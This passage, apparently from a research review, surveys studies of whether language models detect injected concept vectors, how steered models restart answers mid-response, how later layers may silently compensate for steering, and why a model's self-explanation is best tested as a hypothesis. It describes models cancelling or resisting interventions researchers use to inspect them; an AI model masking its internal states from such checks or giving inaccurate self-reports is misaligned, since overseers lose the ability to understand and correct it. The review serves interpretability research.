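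Models don't respond equally to all injected vectors. Qwen3-VL-8B reported only 9% of random vectors, and Opus 4.1 needed much longer random vectors before it reported any. This could mean that detection depends on a vector's meaning, or just that later layers respond less to random directions.

### What the "yes" responds to

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cautions that an injection can itself make a model more likely to answer yes. Lederman and Mahowald found some of this bias in Qwen. At one layer and strength where Qwen detected injections well, it also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At some other layers, though, it reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these false answers.

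*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models detect injections specifically or just anything unusual. In some trials, the researchers left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the usual test, often classified these trials as injections. The models may have chosen "injection" because it was the closest option available, so the researchers added a third option for a manipulated prompt. The models still couldn't tell injections from manipulated prompts. Llama favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "no intervention".

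When a fixated model reports that something is wrong, its report may not show whether the cause is a sentence in the system prompt or a change in its activations. Singh and colleagues argue that passing the usual test doesn't show that a model can introspect, but they don't claim that models can't.

Macar, Lindsey and colleagues give evidence that detection involves more than a push towards "yes" along one direction. They took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts and subtracted one concept's vector from the other's. In 23% of pairs, both the difference and its reverse triggered detection. If detection relied only on one direction, reversing a vector that pushed towards "yes" should have pushed towards "no".

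They also traced how this happens in Gemma 3 27B. By default, "gate" features in later layers promote the answer "no". An injected concept activates many earlier features, which suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their no-injection values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they made the model guess a concept, the same reset lowered the success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%. So the model seems to detect and name concepts by largely separate routes.

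In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model for the label or "none" instead of a yes-or-no answer. Three open models chose the right token in 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Random vectors of the same length produced results below chance. However, the researchers used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, and Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 63% of trials without an injection.

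The two sides partly disagree about what counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply translate it into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents facts about its own states, beyond the computation it needs for any task. Under either definition, a report that "something is unusual" doesn't explain a fixation, because the user still doesn't know which concept is involved.

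### Recovering in the middle of an answer

A steered model sometimes goes off topic and then returns to the question without anyone asking about its state. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered them with unrelated dictionary features throughout their answers. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability.

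The researchers set the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Another language model scored the answers and treated phrases such as "wait, that's not right" as the start of a new attempt. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of answers. In 3.8% of all answers, its last attempt was better than its first, which the researchers count as recovery. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering.

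This isn't enough to show that larger models resist better, because the study tested only one model above 27 billion parameters. A model might also return to the topic without announcing it, and the study doesn't count those cases.

To find features involved in recovery, McKenzie and colleagues compared prompts paired with their own answers to prompts paired with answers to other questions, and identified 26 features whose activity differed. Clamping these to zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Clamping random features with similar activity gave a recovery rate of 4.2%, which is within the margin of error of the original 3.8%. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most of it remained without them. About half were more active on off-topic text and half on relevant text, so it would be misleading to call the group an "off-topic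 detector".

The model may need no information about the steering to restart its answer, because reading the off-topic text is apparently enough to prompt a correction. In one comparison, an unsteered copy given the beginning of an off-topic answer restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, while the steered model restarted in 2% to 3%. Steering makes the correction harder. About 50% of the steered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 95% of the unsteered copy's.

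What happens after the restart is less clear. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 recoveries and scored how relevant the steered text was under three conditions:

| Steered text | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Written from the start of an answer | 8.7 |
| Written after a relevant passage from an unsteered answer | 30.4 |
| Written after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

Relevant text helps the model stay on topic, but that accounts for only about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may help more than an ordinary passage does, or the model may be counteracting the steering internally. The comparison probably also favours the model's own text, because only cases where the later attempt was better count as recoveries.

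### When steering has a weak effect

If steering hardly changes a model's answers, the direction may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or the model may have compensated for the steering. Visible restarts are too rare to hide a large effect in most experiments, but silent compensation could hide more. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier findings that later layers compensated for the removal of an earlier one, and that steering became less effective in larger models.

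Before ruling a direction out, a researcher can check whether the model compensated for the steering. Suppose she steers a model towards lighthouses and grades only the final paragraph of each answer. She would miss the effect in an answer that begins with lighthouses and then returns to the question, so she should record where in the answer they appear. She can also measure whether the push is still present several layers later. If it is and the behaviour doesn't change, the direction is more likely to be irrelevant. If later layers have cancelled the push, she can hold the direction at its steered value there too and see whether the behaviour appears, using random directions as a control.

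Recovery also depends on the steering strength and the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, it was most common slightly below the strength that brought first attempts down to 30, while stronger steering often made the output too repetitive for the model to recover. Telling the model to stop and get back on track whenever its answer went off topic raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. A system prompt with a similar instruction could therefore make the same vector look weaker.

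### Using a model's own account as evidence

A model's explanation is easiest to check when it blames the prompt, as Grok's did, because the developer can read the system prompt.

Models can also describe some tendencies they acquired in training. Lindsey cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. He also cites a study by Plunkett and colleagues in which models accurately reported how much weight they had learned to give different factors in a decision. But a model may be able to describe a tendency without knowing where it came from. For example, it might correctly say that it likes metaphors about goblins but be unable to identify the reward that made them common.

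Reports about current activations are less reliable, although training can improve them. Rivera and Africa (2026) trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts that weren't in the training. These concepts were also injected, and a model that recognises them may not recognise a state that arose without injection.

A model's explanation of its own unexpected behaviour is best treated as a hypothesis to test. Suppose the model says it mentioned a lighthouse because it was thinking about guidance. A researcher can project out a direction for guidance while the model answers the original question, then count how often it mentions lighthouses. If it mentions them as often as before, the explanation is probably wrong, provided the edit really removed the concept. The researcher can also project out the direction only while the model explains itself. If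 this changes the explanation, but the first edit didn't change how often lighthouses appeared, guidance influenced the explanation but not the behaviour.
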